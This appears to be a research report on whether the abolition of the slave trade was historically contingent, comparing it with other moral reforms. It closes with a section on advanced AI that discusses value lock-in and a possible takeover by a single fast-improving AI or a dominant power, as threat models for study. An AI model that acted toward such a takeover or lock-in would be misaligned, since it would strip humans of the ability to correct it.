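Brown's estimates vary. He told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely" given the world of the eighteenth. Elsewhere he has said only that today's consensus against slavery was not inevitable, adding that he was not calling it unlikely or highly contingent. These statements concern different events, and an improbable movement can still make later ones probable. He also says that nobody can prove or disprove the point.

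Morgan, too, calls the end of the slave trade "an improbable event", and notes that the Commons dismissed the first Quaker petition out of hand in 1783, less than ten years before it voted for gradual abolition. This shows how much the change would have surprised people in 1783, but it is weaker evidence that the change was improbable, because people often fail to see the causes of what is about to happen.

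### MacAskill's argument

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill asks how people alive today can affect the distant future. He judges a change by multiplying its significance, persistence and contingency. Contingency matters because a change that would have come anyway adds little. The end of slavery is his main historical example of a change in values that scores highly on all three. He uses "abolition" to mean the end of slavery itself, which was a larger change than the end of the Atlantic trade and harder to bring about.

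MacAskill argues mainly by ruling out other explanations. He follows Drescher in rejecting economic decline as the cause of abolition, and adds that emancipation raised the price of sugar by about half and cost British consumers £21 million over seven years.

He also does not think that machines would later have made slaves useless. Growers in the American South did not widely mechanise cotton and sugar cane harvesting until after the Second World War, and many slaves in history were domestic servants, concubines or skilled workers, including bankers and managers in ancient Greece. Brown makes the same point to 80,000 Hours. He adds that owners have valued slaves as luxuries, as soldiers and for sex, and that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

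MacAskill considers whether liberal ideas would have ended slavery through their own logic. He argues that liberal societies can tolerate an inconsistency for a very long time. For example, the United States conscripted men for the war in Vietnam, and its constitution still permits forced labour as a punishment for crime.

He also finds no general trend towards free labour. After the Black Death, serfdom grew harsher in parts of eastern Europe while it was disappearing in the west. Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers, and the Soviet camps and related systems held six million people at their peak in 1946. Even with British pressure, legal slavery lasted until 1942 in Ethiopia, 1962 in Saudi Arabia and 1980 in Mauritania.

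He concludes cautiously, asking readers to be open to the idea that the end of slavery was contingent. In an earlier interview with 80,000 Hours, he offered even odds as one possible guess at whether a society with today's technology would have banned it. The evidence supports this caution. Nazi and Soviet forced labour shows that moral progress can reverse, but both systems ended within decades, and neither government restored a legal market in human beings.

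Wyman-McCarthy, a historian of the British movement, thinks MacAskill has the scholarship broadly right, since almost all recent work at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. But he notices that MacAskill stresses the choices of activists, while Brown stresses the unusual moment after the American war. MacAskill's hero is Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who had seen slavery in Barbados and used theatrical protests to shame fellow Quakers who held slaves.

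Determined people could have started a movement elsewhere at another time if the choices of activists were decisive, but if the moment was decisive, people like Lay might have appeared in every generation and achieved nothing. Lay protested half a century before the American war, and no national campaign followed in his lifetime. That favours Brown's emphasis on the moment, although the Quakers whom Lay helped to persuade later supplied the movement's first organisers.

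Wyman-McCarthy also notes that recent historians see several overlapping movements where older ones saw one, and that the rise of antislavery opinion in Britain is a different subject from the end of slavery. Most of Brown's evidence is about the rise of that opinion, so it cannot by itself show that slavery would have survived without British antislavery opinion.

### Revolts and wars

Schliesser faults MacAskill's book for leaving out revolution and war, and does not recall it mentioning the American Civil War. That war freed nearly four million people, about five times as many as Parliament freed in the 1830s, and the defeat of the slave South helped close the Cuban market.

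MacAskill could reply that wars are at least as contingent as campaigns. The Union might have lost, and the rebels of Saint-Domingue might have failed as those of Guadeloupe did. These wars don't make the end of slavery inevitable, but they do show that slavery faced several threats, some of which did not depend on whether Clarkson wrote a prize essay. MacAskill gives such threats too little weight in his treatment of France. He calls the emancipation of 1794 half-hearted and points out that Jacques-Pierre Brissot, who founded the French antislavery society, took the idea from a visit to London. But the decree of 1794 owed much more to the revolt in Saint-Domingue than to Brissot's society.

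Schliesser also objects that MacAskill exaggerates how universal slavery was, because many cultures did without it and some early Stoics arguably opposed it. If so, rejecting slavery was less strange than MacAskill suggests. These examples do less to weaken Brown's argument, which is about organised movements to end slavery for everyone. A society that never had slaves had no need of such a movement, and the Stoics did not start one.

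### Economic and social change

Kent and Lazarus, in *What We Owe the Past*, attack MacAskill from the left for treating moral and economic causes as if they worked separately. They say he dismisses Eric Williams without engaging with him. They also say he cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn described his own findings as consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. They add that MacAskill leaves out how Lay's hatred of slavery was part of a wider hostility to market values.

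Whether the complaint about Blackburn holds depends on which of Williams's theses is meant. Williams argued that economic change ended slavery and also, as The New York Review of Books notes, that slavery had helped to pay for Britain's industrial growth. A historian can accept that slavery helped to build capitalism and still doubt that capitalism then destroyed it. Jacobin's *Slavery, Capitalism, and the Politics of Abolition* (2024) quotes Blackburn's later work, which describes the "second slavery" in the United States, Brazil and Cuba after the Haitian Revolution as more durable and more productive than the slavery before it.

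Other historians look to changes in ideas and feelings. According to the essay excerpted in History News Network's *American Slavery and ‘the Relentless Unforeseen’*, David Brion Davis found a turning point around 1750, when people in several Western countries came to believe they could remake society by reason. Montesquieu refuted the old legal defences of slavery in France, and the Quaker John Woolman published his first tract against slavery in Philadelphia in 1754. By the mid-1770s, some reformers in America, Britain and France considered slavery purely evil. The essay describes the end of slavery as astonishing but not accidental. Davis himself combined several kinds of cause, and his 2008 lecture in *American and British Slave Trade Abolition in Perspective* names political, ideological, religious and economic factors.

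Brown now gives such changes more weight than he did when he wrote his book, but he questions which way some of the causes ran. Britons were turning against public executions and flogging in the same decades. He told 80,000 Hours that the antislavery movement, which might seem to be a product of this general dislike of cruelty, also spread it, and that opposition to whipping in the navy grew partly out of opposition to whipping on plantations. He rejects the idea that wealth and education bring humane values, since the richest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery. If he had to defend an economic explanation, he would choose one about the middle classes, who were gaining political influence, owned no slaves and resented those who did.

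The Netherlands is the best test of these theories. It had a modern commercial economy, yet Dutch petitions against slavery attracted almost no signatures, as MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, so prosperity and commerce were not enough to produce an abolition movement. But the Dutch case doesn't prove that every other country would also have failed to produce one. If social change gave each of several countries a modest chance of producing a movement, some would fail, even though the chance of all of them failing was small.

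### One connected wave

MacAskill admits that we can't estimate how likely abolition was by counting how often it happened in similar circumstances, because slavery ended only once, in a single wave that spread around the world. He asks instead whether its end was like the adoption of electricity, which any society would probably have taken up once it had the idea, or like the wearing of neckties, a local habit that became global because influential people had it.

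Nearly two hundred states now ban slavery, but they did not come to do so independently. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that what looks like many cultures converging is often one powerful culture exporting its customs, and gave monogamy as another example. The early opponents of slavery were connected too. Wesley copied from Benezet, and Danish ministers watched the House of Commons. The Saint-Domingue revolt comes closest to an independent case, but it took place during the French Revolution and benefited from it.

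MacAskill says he would take the independent appearance of antislavery ideas among different groups of liberal thinkers as strong evidence that liberalism made the end of slavery likely. This test is reasonable but hard to apply to people who read the same books. Montesquieu influenced writers on both sides of the Atlantic, so antislavery groups in Paris and Philadelphia may have had a common cause. The existence of both groups would not show whether that cause was itself likely.

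Slavery had died out in England and France by the end of the twelfth century without a mass movement, but serfdom replaced it, and both countries later built slave empires overseas. In China, several rulers restricted or abolished slavery, often during struggles for power, but it came back under new dynasties until the final abolition of 1909. These cases suggest that government action or economic change can end slavery in one place without a movement like Britain's, but that such endings often did not last or did not stop the same state from enslaving people elsewhere.

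### What each answer would mean

If the slave trade could not have been ended without Britain, one power was enough to end it, but the world was lucky that Britain turned against it. If other centres of opposition could have ended the trade, Britain mainly determined when and how it ended. The British movement may itself have been likely or unlikely to arise, so there are four possibilities.

| | Others would have ended the trade eventually | Others would not have ended it |
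|---|---|---|
| **A British movement was likely** | Britain brought the end forward | One power was enough, and little luck was involved |
| **A British movement was unlikely** | Luck affected the date more than the result | One power was enough, but only by luck |

Brown doubts that other countries would have acted without Britain, and he thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

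The evidence from other countries supports only part of this. The United States and Haiti acted without British pressure, but neither made a sustained effort to stop other countries' ships, and Brazil and Cuba were still buying captives in large numbers in the 1840s. Without Britain, the trade to those markets would probably have lasted decades longer.

The claim that abolition would never have come without Britain is harder to defend. By 1865 the United States had a large army, no slave states and a strong interest in Cuba, and it might have taken on Britain's role in the Caribbean. But this too assumes that the rest of history would have stayed the same. When 80,000 Hours asked Brown for the least bad argument that slavery was bound to end, he suggested that the American Revolution might have made its end inevitable, though he does not believe this. On that view, abolition did not depend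 on either Britain or the United States alone, because the quarrel between them had made slavery a political issue in both countries.

### A small calculation

This example is the report's own, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a world has *n* equally strong powers that all accept some grave wrong, and each has a probability *p* of coming to dissent within a given period, independently of the others. Each power fails to dissent with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that none of them dissents is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

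To correct a wrong everywhere, a dissenting power must also get the others to follow. A sole ruler can impose the change by decree, much as the Act of 1807 bound every British colony. In a world of ten powers, nine other states can refuse. The table sets *p* at 0.1 and assumes that the chance of getting the others to follow falls as the number of powers grows.

| Number of powers | Chance that at least one dissents | Assumed chance of carrying the others | Chance of a general reform |
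|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

More powers make dissent more likely but also make it harder for a dissenter to prevail, so an intermediate number can be best. With a sole power, the chance of reform cannot exceed 0.10, even with perfect obedience, because reform depends on one government changing its mind. With ten powers, there is usually a dissenter, but it usually fails to bring about reform.

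The ranking depends on the invented numbers, including *p*. A sole power would do better than three if a dissenter among the three had less than about a one-in-three chance of carrying the others. When *p* is 0.5, the results for one, three and ten powers are 0.45, 0.44 and 0.10, so one power does slightly better than three. When *p* is 0.01, they are about 0.009, 0.015 and 0.010, so even ten powers narrowly beat one. Several powers therefore compare better with one when dissent is rare, as Brown believes it was.

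The table also gives several dissenters the same chance as one of getting the other powers to follow. If each dissenter has a separate chance instead, the results become 0.09, 0.14 and 0.10, and ten powers now do better than one.

Real powers are not equally influential. Suppose each of the ten has a 0.1 chance of dissenting. One is like Britain, with a 0.5 chance of carrying the others if it dissents, and the other nine are like Denmark, with a 0.02 chance each. The chance that some power dissents and carries the others is then about 0.07, and the large power alone accounts for 0.05 of that. Nine extra powers add little if none of them can influence the rest, although each can still stop doing wrong itself.

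Real powers are also not independent of one another. If all ten always changed their minds together, the chance that any of them dissents would fall from 0.65 to 0.10, the same as for a single power. But once one dissented, the rest would already agree, so shared influences make a first dissenter less likely but help a reform spread. Influence from abroad can also discourage reform, as when the revolution in France and the revolt in Saint-Domingue made British politicians less willing to act in the 1790s.

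The history of the slave trade is not enough to estimate the missing numbers. One success is compatible with a wide range of values for *p*, and people study this case because it succeeded. The chance of dissent also depends on the period considered. A power with a 0.1 chance of dissenting in each century has a 0.41 chance of dissenting at least once in five centuries. Even *n* is uncertain, because although ships of seven nations carried almost all the captives, counting those nations leaves out the rebels of Saint-Domingue and gives Denmark the same weight as Britain. It is also hard to estimate from Britain's record how likely a dissenting power is to make the others follow, because the trade ended only after Brazil had built a government able to enforce its ban and the United States had fought a civil war.

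## Other moral reforms, spread by one power or by many

The end of the slave trade is only one case, so this section compares it with the end of other practices that were once widely accepted and that most governments now forbid. Some ended on the orders of a single ruler, and some after small states acted first. One had largely disappeared before any government enforced a ban. Political scientists have two main accounts of how such bans spread from state to state.

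### Dominant powers and cascades

In *Global prohibition regimes*, Nadelmann (1990) studied rules that nearly all states have written into their criminal law, such as those against piracy, slavery, counterfeiting and drug trafficking. Governments promote such rules partly because no state can police cross-border crime alone or with a single partner. Moral and emotional motives also matter, and Nadelmann includes prejudice, fear and the urge to convert others among them, as well as compassion.

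The typical rule develops in four or five stages. At first most societies regard the activity as legitimate, and states often take part in it. Jurists, religious groups and other campaigners then redefine it as an evil. Next they press all states to ban it and sign treaties. If they succeed, police in most of the world begin to act against it, and in some cases it shrinks to a small scale in obscure places. Nadelmann thinks that whether a rule reaches this last stage depends mainly on how easily the police can detect and stop the activity. The rules that become global usually concern cross-border activities and mirror the criminal laws of the states that have dominated the world.

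*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives dominant states a smaller role. It defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for a particular kind of actor, such as a state. In its account, campaigners first persuade a few governments to adopt a new norm. Once enough have done so, others follow quickly in a "norm cascade", even without pressure from their own citizens, because they want to be accepted as legitimate or respectable members of international society. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

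Finnemore and Sikkink find that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. It also matters whether these include "critical" states, those whose refusal would defeat the norm's purpose, such as land mine producers in a ban on mines. About 60 states supported that ban by May 1997. Britain and France, which both produced mines, began to support it in the middle of the year, and more than 120 states signed the treaty in December, although the United States refused. In *Norms without the Great Powers*, Bower describes a series of major treaties that were created without the United States, China, India or Russia, and often despite their opposition.

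Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has a theory of why cascades start or can tell in advance when one will. Their account therefore describes reforms that have already spread better than it predicts whether the next one will spread.

Both accounts also rely heavily on campaigners who persuade people across borders, and Kaufmann and Pape argue that the slave trade should have been an easy case for such theories. Belief in universal human dignity was spreading, and activists who were in touch across several countries appealed to it. Yet foreign persuasion had almost no effect on British policy. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that cooperation can weaken a costly moral effort, because each partner starts to ask whether it is bearing more than its share. A state that meets opposition abroad, however, may persist out of national pride.

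But their evidence comes from the most expensive case they could find, and they note that most research on persuasion covers reforms that cost states little. Persuasion may work well for cheap reforms and badly for expensive ones. They also cite the political scientist Audie Klotz, who concluded that domestic politics alone could not explain American sanctions against South Africa.

### Widow-burning in British India

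Sati, or "suttee" in British documents, was the burning of a Hindu widow on her husband's funeral pyre. It was never widespread in India, but officials recorded hundreds of cases a year in Bengal, which the East India Company ruled for Britain. In December 1829 the governor-general, Lord William Bentinck, made it culpable homicide to help burn a widow, whether or not she had agreed. Anyone who used force, or who helped burn a widow too drugged to choose, could be sentenced to death.

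Bentinck had reason to be careful, because he had been governor of Madras in 1806, when Indian soldiers at Vellore mutinied over what they saw as an attack on their religious customs. He consulted 49 army officers and five judges before acting. Some advisers suggested that officials should suppress sati quietly, without a law. He replied in *Bentinck's Minute on Sati* that Parliament required the government to rule by law. He added that caution had made sense when Britain had powerful neighbours in India, but "now that we are supreme" he preferred an open ban that rested on its moral goodness and on Britain's power to enforce it.

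This is as clear a case as any of a dominant power ending a wrong because nobody could stop it from doing so. But by then the Company had controlled Bengal for more than sixty years. Bentinck himself reported a general opinion that its earlier interference had done more harm than good by giving the ceremony a kind of official approval.

Indians were divided over the ban on sati. According to BBC's *Sati*, leading Indian reformers had recommended a more gradual approach, but 300 eminent Hindus, led by the reformer Rammohun Roy, thanked Bentinck for the ban. Orthodox Hindus appealed against the ban to the Privy Council in London, which upheld it in 1832. The University of Nottingham notes that nobody in the debate consulted the women whom sati threatened.

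The ban did not cover the princely states, which made up about a third of India and whose rulers kept control of their internal affairs. The Company expected the princes to follow its example. According to a Reviews in History review of the historian Andrea Major's *Sovereignty and Social Reform in India*, officials gradually lost patience and from 1845 made it their policy to push the princes into banning sati. All of them had done so by 1860. In Jodhpur, widows and concubines of the ruling family continued to burn themselves until the middle of the century, according to the Center for History and New Media's *Object, Sati Handprints*. British officials had made the same mistake as the abolitionists, who had expected other slave-trading nations to follow Britain's example, but the princes were much weaker than France or the United States.

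Britain later weakened its law against sati. After the rebellion of 1857, the government wanted to placate high-caste Hindus, so it adopted a penal code drafted by Thomas Macaulay, a son of the abolitionist Zachary Macaulay. From 1862, people who had helped to burn a widow could plead that she had consented, which reduced the crime from homicide to abetting suicide. The BBC counts 41 recorded cases between independence in 1947 and 1987, when the burning of eighteen-year-old Roop Kanwar caused an outcry. India's government then restored the death penalty for helping in a sati and made it a crime to glorify the practice. One dominant power had been enough to make sati illegal, but it relaxed the law when its interests changed.

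### Footbinding in China

Chinese families bound the feet of young girls to keep them small, which deformed the bones and left many women in pain for life. The Manchu emperors, who conquered China in the 1640s and whose own people did not bind feet, banned footbinding but gave up the ban in 1668 because they could not enforce it.

The custom ended more than two centuries later, mainly through private action. Christian missionaries founded the first society against it in the 1870s, and Chinese reformers such as Kang Youwei founded others in the following decades. The political scientist Gerry Mackie has explained why their method worked. A mother might hate the practice and still bind her daughter's feet, because respectable families would not accept a bride with natural feet. No family could safely stop alone. Members of the societies therefore promised not to bind their daughters' feet or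 let their sons marry women with bound feet. Once enough families in a district had joined, their daughters could find husbands among the members, and other families lost their reason to continue.

The American researcher Sidney Gamble found that in Ding county, south-west of Beijing, 99 percent of women born before 1890 had bound feet, but none of the girls born after 1919 did. The Empress Dowager issued an edict against footbinding in 1902, and the new republic banned it in 1912. Enforcement was weak, and in some remote areas footbinding lasted into the 1940s. The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates give campaigners less credit for its decline. They argue that binding kept girls sitting at home to spin and weave, and that it lost its use when factory cloth destroyed this work. On either explanation, the decisions of many separate families mattered more than any government's, although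 Japan banned footbinding in its colony of Taiwan in 1915.

### Women's suffrage

In September 1893 New Zealand, still a British colony with fewer than a million people, became the first self-governing country to give all adult women the vote. The campaign had help from abroad. The World Economic Forum's *New Zealand was the first country where women won the right to vote* (2018) reports that Mary Leavitt of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, an American organisation that campaigned against alcohol, came in 1885 to set up local branches. These became the country's first national women's organisation. They led petition drives that collected 9,000 signatures in 1891 and nearly 32,000 in 1893, from almost a quarter of New Zealand's women.

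Luck also played a part. According to Te Ara's *Votes for women*, an official encyclopedia entry, the upper house had rejected the reform twice. The premier, Richard Seddon, lobbied its members to reject it again, but two of them changed sides to embarrass him, and it passed by 20 votes to 18.

American activists thus helped women in New Zealand win the vote 27 years before American women had it nationwide. Several western states and territories had given women the vote earlier, beginning with Wyoming in 1869. Utah followed in 1870, but Congress took the vote away from Utah's women in 1887 in a law against Mormon polygamy. London did not interfere in this way in New Zealand, so the reform there survived.

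Finnemore and Sikkink use women's suffrage as their main example of a cascade. Twenty countries adopted it between 1848, when American campaigners held their first women's rights convention, and 1930, or about one every four years. In the next twenty years 48 more did so, more than two a year. Every country that acted before 1930 had faced strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but some that acted later had faced none. Ramirez, Soysal and Shanahan, in *The Changing Logic of Political Citizenship*, studied 133 countries from 1890 to 1990 and likewise found that international influences became more important and domestic ones less.

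*Women & the Vote* (Teele 2020) counts more than thirty countries with equal suffrage by 1930, probably because it uses today's countries, including several that were then part of the Soviet Union. Twenty was about a third of the states that existed in 1930, but thirty is only about a sixth of the 177 countries in Teele's data. The one-third threshold therefore depends partly on what counts as a state.

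Teele also finds that a conqueror or colonial ruler imposed women's suffrage in 28 percent of countries, so some of the cascade after 1930 was not imitation. In the largest group, 44 percent of countries, women gained the vote after some men already had it. Teele argues that politicians in these countries supported reform when they faced strong competition and expected women to vote for them. This resembles the saintly logroll, except that suffrage campaigners could offer votes as well as legitimacy.

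Women's suffrage has lasted, and every new constitution since 1950 that gave men the vote has given it to women on the same terms. Switzerland refused women the vote until 1971, but this did not deprive women in other countries of theirs.

### The isolation of apartheid South Africa

Apartheid was the system of white rule and enforced racial separation that South Africa's government built from 1948. India had already broken off trade with South Africa in 1946 over discrimination against people of Indian descent. In November 1962 the United Nations General Assembly called for sanctions against South Africa by 67 votes to 16. New Zealand, which had led on women's suffrage, voted against, as did Britain, France and the United States.

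Sanctions did little damage to South Africa's economy when its main trading partners ignored them. The UN Security Council made an arms embargo compulsory in 1977. In 1985, during an uprising in the Black townships, large foreign banks refused to renew their loans, and in 1986 the United States Congress restricted trade with South Africa and investment there, overriding President Reagan's veto. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, still opposed most sanctions. The government released Nelson Mandela in 1990, and in 1994 South Africans of all races voted in a general election for the first time.

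How much foreign pressure contributed to this is uncertain. The economist Philip Levy has argued that trade sanctions had only a modest effect, and that the costs of apartheid itself and the collapse of the Soviet Union, which removed the government's fear of a communist takeover, mattered more. Finnemore and Sikkink think the government's need for international legitimacy was part of the reason. Strikes and protests by Black South Africans had also made the country increasingly hard to govern. It is safer to conclude that small and newly independent states made apartheid an international issue, and that the economic pressure became serious only when richer countries and their banks joined in.

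### Drug prohibition

China was the first state to act against opium, banning its sale for smoking in 1729. It could not defend the ban in the following century, when Britain fought two wars with China and forced it to open its market to the drug.

The United States took up the cause in the twentieth century, calling a meeting of thirteen countries in Shanghai in 1909 that led to a first treaty in 1912. Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter, in *Change is Possible*, find that the resulting system dealt almost entirely with supply, and that until 1961 its main principle was to regulate drugs rather than prohibit them. American governments wanted more, and in 1943 they got Britain and the Netherlands to promise to end legal opium smoking in the Asian colonies that Japan had occupied. From 1986 an American law threatened to cut aid to countries that did not cooperate against drugs. In the early 2000s,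 the sociologist Harry Levine wrote that every country in the world had drug prohibition.

Few moral rules have spread as far as drug prohibition, yet many informed people think it is a mistake. *Beyond punitive prohibition* quotes a 1998 open letter to the UN secretary-general, whose signatories included judges, members of parliament and Nobel laureates. They wanted drug policy to be based on science, public health and human rights instead of fear and punishment. Supporters of prohibition answer that legalising drugs would lead to more users and more addiction. Uruguay and Canada have since legalised the sale of cannabis, and *The global drug prohibition regime* (Sanchéz-Avilés and Ditrych, 2018) describes an "increasingly less prohibitionist world".

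Drug prohibition is a useful control because one can explain its spread without deciding whether it is right. A dominant state wanted it, could press other states to adopt it, and met little resistance from governments that had few reasons to defend drug users. British pressure on Brazil and Portugal worked in a similar way. The evidence that the slave trade was a grave wrong is what it did to the captives, and Britain's success in ending it does not add to that evidence.

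If governments copy one another, a reform's spread among many of them is not much better evidence that it is right than its spread by one power. In 1907 Indiana passed a law for the compulsory sterilisation of people it considered unfit to have children. By the late 1930s about thirty American states, as well as Denmark, Germany, Sweden, Norway and Finland, had passed such laws. No dominant power had forced them to, and each could point to the others as proof that the policy was modern and respectable. Agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it independently and when they include those who bear the consequences.

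### The cases compared

The row on the slave trade summarises the earlier history.

| Reform | First mover | Its power | Adopters before wide spread | Use of force | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the slave trade | Denmark, 1792; Britain, 1807 | Denmark weak; Britain strongest at sea | Denmark, Britain, the United States and Haiti by 1808 | Seizures at sea, attacks on harbours | Lasting |
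| Ban on widow-burning in India | British government of Bengal, 1829 | Supreme in India | One | Criminal law; pressure on princes | Rare cases continued; law weakened in 1862, tightened in 1987 |
| End of footbinding | Private societies, 1870s | None beyond persuasion | No states; groups of families | Little until the practice was in decline | Lasting |
| Women's suffrage | New Zealand, 1893 | A small colony | Twenty to thirty countries by 1930 | Imposed in 28 percent of countries | Lasting |
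| Isolation of South Africa | India, 1946 | Weak, and still under British rule | 67 states backed sanctions in 1962 | Embargoes; armed resistance by South Africans | Majority rule since 1994 |
| Drug prohibition | China, 1729; the United States, 1909 | China lost two wars over opium; the United States became dominant | Thirteen states met in 1909 | Threats to aid; police and military action | Loosening for cannabis |

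### Why some reforms needed a dominant power

Nadelmann's emphasis on borders fits some of the cases in this table. The slave trade and the drug trade both crossed borders, and a dominant power worked longest in those two cases to make other states comply. Widow-burning did not cross borders, but a dominant power ended it because it governed the place where it was practiced. Apartheid was a wrong inside one country, yet much of the world imposed sanctions over it. Whether a wrong crosses borders affects how much foreign cooperation a reformer needs, but it does not determine who will try to end the wrong.

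A better explanation is whether countries that refuse to join can undo the reform. Slavers could escape British patrols by changing flags. Drug production also moves between countries, as it did when Turkey banned the opium poppy in the early 1970s and Mexican producers took over much of the American heroin market. Apartheid itself did not cross borders, but sanctions on South Africa had the same weakness, because any country that kept trading could take the business others had given up. In each case, the first country to act achieved little abroad until the states that mattered most had joined or submitted.

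By contrast, New Zealand's women's suffrage reform took full effect there from the first election, whatever other states did. The earlier calculation of how many powers help assumed that a dissenter had to get the others to follow before a wrong could be corrected everywhere. With suffrage, each state that acted corrected the wrong within its own borders, so more independent states meant more places where the reform could begin and few ways to stop it.

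The end of footbinding shows that a reform which others can undo does not always need a dominant power. A single family that stopped binding put its daughter at a disadvantage, just as a single carrier that left the slave trade lost business to its rivals. Families solved this problem by promising to stop together, which worked because a few hundred households in one district were enough and neighbours could see who kept the promise. The slave-trading states were also few, but they gained from breaking their promises, while a family gained from keeping its promise as long as its neighbours did the same.

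The victims' ability to speak for themselves explains less about whether a practice ends. Women campaigned for their own vote and Black South Africans for their own freedom, but the girls whose feet were bound were too young to organise, and British officials did not ask widows what they wanted. All four practices became rare or disappeared. The ability to speak seems to matter more for what happens afterwards. Women with the vote can punish a government that tries to take it back. Widows had no part in the 1862 decision to weaken the law that protected them, and the Africans whom Britain freed at sea had as little say in what happened to them.

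Six cases are too few to establish any of these explanations. With suffrage, for instance, states that refused the reform could not undo it elsewhere, and the people denied the vote could organise, so it is unclear which of the two made the reform last.

### Reforms that failed

The larger weakness of the comparison is selection bias. Kaufmann and Pape chose British abolition because it was exceptionally costly and successful. That is a sensible way to study how such an effort can happen, but it doesn't show how often similar efforts fail. Estimating that would require a list of all the attempts, including those that historians have mostly forgotten.

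Temperance, the campaign against alcohol, failed, although Finnemore and Sikkink point out that many of the same people organised the successful campaign for women's suffrage. In New Zealand the same organisation led both. The United States, already the world's largest economy, prohibited alcohol from 1920 to 1933, but most of the world did not follow. A skilled international movement and a powerful sponsor were therefore not enough to spread the reform.

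Finnemore and Sikkink attribute the difference to the content of the causes, citing a theory that norms spread best if they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm or promise legal equality. This fits the slave trade and suffrage, but campaigners against alcohol also spoke of beaten wives and hungry children, and drug prohibition spread although its case was no stronger on either ground. A simpler explanation is that drinking was common among voters and rulers in most of the powerful states, which associated opium smoking largely with foreigners and colonial subjects. If so, the success of a moral cause may depend more on whose habits it would change than on how much harm it would prevent.

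Looking only at successful reforms distorts the case for many centres of power as much as the case for one. For each small state whose reform spread, as New Zealand's did, there may have been several whose reforms nobody copied. Dominant rulers also failed, as when the Manchu emperors banned footbinding and then abandoned the ban. Nor can the comparison include wrongs that almost everyone still accepts, because they are not yet generally recognised as wrongs.

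## What the case implies when a few states and companies hold advanced AI

If slavery ended partly by luck, as MacAskill argues, people today may well accept other grave wrongs that no movement has yet ended. He fears that advanced AI could make such wrongs permanent.

### From abolition to value lock-in

MacAskill calls this danger value lock-in, meaning that one set of values governs for so long that later correction becomes very unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the main steps of the argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on Overcoming Bias. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, could copy itself exactly onto new machines and so last indefinitely. People in power could give it their own goals, and their values would then outlive them. If one value system also became dominant across the world,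 most likely by conquest, no competitor would be left to dislodge it.

An empire able to lock in its values in 1750 would have locked in slavery. MacAskill therefore wants to preserve a variety of cultures and political systems, and to allow a "long reflection", perhaps lasting centuries, before humanity does anything irreversible. He also considers international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous. He admits that this is paradoxical, because some institutions would have to be locked in to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

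Hanson thinks MacAskill confuses a takeover, in which an immortal power rules the world and forbids change, with competition that gradually makes the fittest values the most common without anyone taking over. Immortality alone would not produce a takeover, since many immortals could go on competing. It would not keep values stable either, since nations, cities and firms can last for centuries and their values often change greatly. Hanson thinks a takeover is unlikely because it would require a single AI to improve so fast that it overtook everyone else combined. He also thinks MacAskill's remedy is dangerous, because a central authority strong enough to restrain competition while humanity reflects could itself cause lock-in.

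The history of the slave trade supports this last objection. The Privy Council could overrule every colonial assembly, and used that power to keep the trade open. Hanson's examples of changing institutions are less reassuring. Nations and firms often change because rivals threaten them, members leave or a new generation takes over. A dominant power with obedient AI might face none of these pressures. The Atlantic slave trade lasted more than 350 years even without lock-in, and lock-in would not have to be permanent to be a disaster.

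### Whether the powerful would come to agree

If powerful people could be relied on to do what is right, their number would hardly matter. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In it, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse report that a surprising number of their early readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is right and doing it, but they disagree, partly because of how slavery ended.

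They cite British pressure on other countries to give up slavery as an example of power producing agreement, and compare it with the United States government's pressure on the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890. Such agreement is poor evidence of what people would conclude if nobody could pressure them. Britain's success in spreading abolition is therefore a reason to be less confident that the next dominant power will find the right values on its own.

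MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that much past progress came from mistreated groups who protested and organised. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens cannot protest or organise. Developers might one day create digital minds, AI systems whose welfare matters morally, and design them to enjoy servitude and never complain.

Better advice or greater wealth probably won't solve the problem. Politicians choose advisers who share their worldview, and people may choose AI advisers in the same way. Billionaires give away only about 6 percent of what their fortunes could earn in a year. Philosophy gives little reason for optimism either. If there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, they may be so strange that people who learned them would not want to act on them. If there are none, people who start from different values have no obvious reason to end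 up with the same ones.

MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in moral trade, in which a minority that cares intensely about something trades for it with a majority that cares little about it. For example, people who wanted an ordinary human utopia could keep the Milky Way, and a minority with more demanding aims could have the other galaxies.

Britain tried something like moral trade when it paid Spain to restrict its slave trade, but Spain took the money and largely broke its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI could make contracts unbreakable, which would solve that problem. Unbreakable contracts would still not help victims who have nothing to trade. When Parliament paid compensation in the 1830s, the money went to the slave owners, not to the slaves. Moral trade also invites extortion, since someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat them unless a person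 who cared about them paid.

### The estimate of 10,000 to a million powerholders

Moral trade can help only if somebody with power holds the right view. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses this point to estimate that about 10,000 to 1,000,000 people should share power over the long-term future, assuming they differ from one another as much as randomly chosen people do.

The main model has three types of powerholder. "Bodhisattvas" want to use as many resources as possible to promote what is actually good. "Rivals" want as many for incompatible purposes. "Easygoers" are content with a modest share near home and leave distant galaxies to the other two. If there are *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals, the future achieves *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its potential value.

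With few powerholders there will probably be no bodhisattva at all, so each additional person is another chance of getting one. Once there are enough to make a bodhisattva or rival almost certain, adding more no longer changes the expected result. Forethought estimates how rare bodhisattvas are by multiplying three guesses:

- 0.1 to 50 percent of people are committed enough to doing good.
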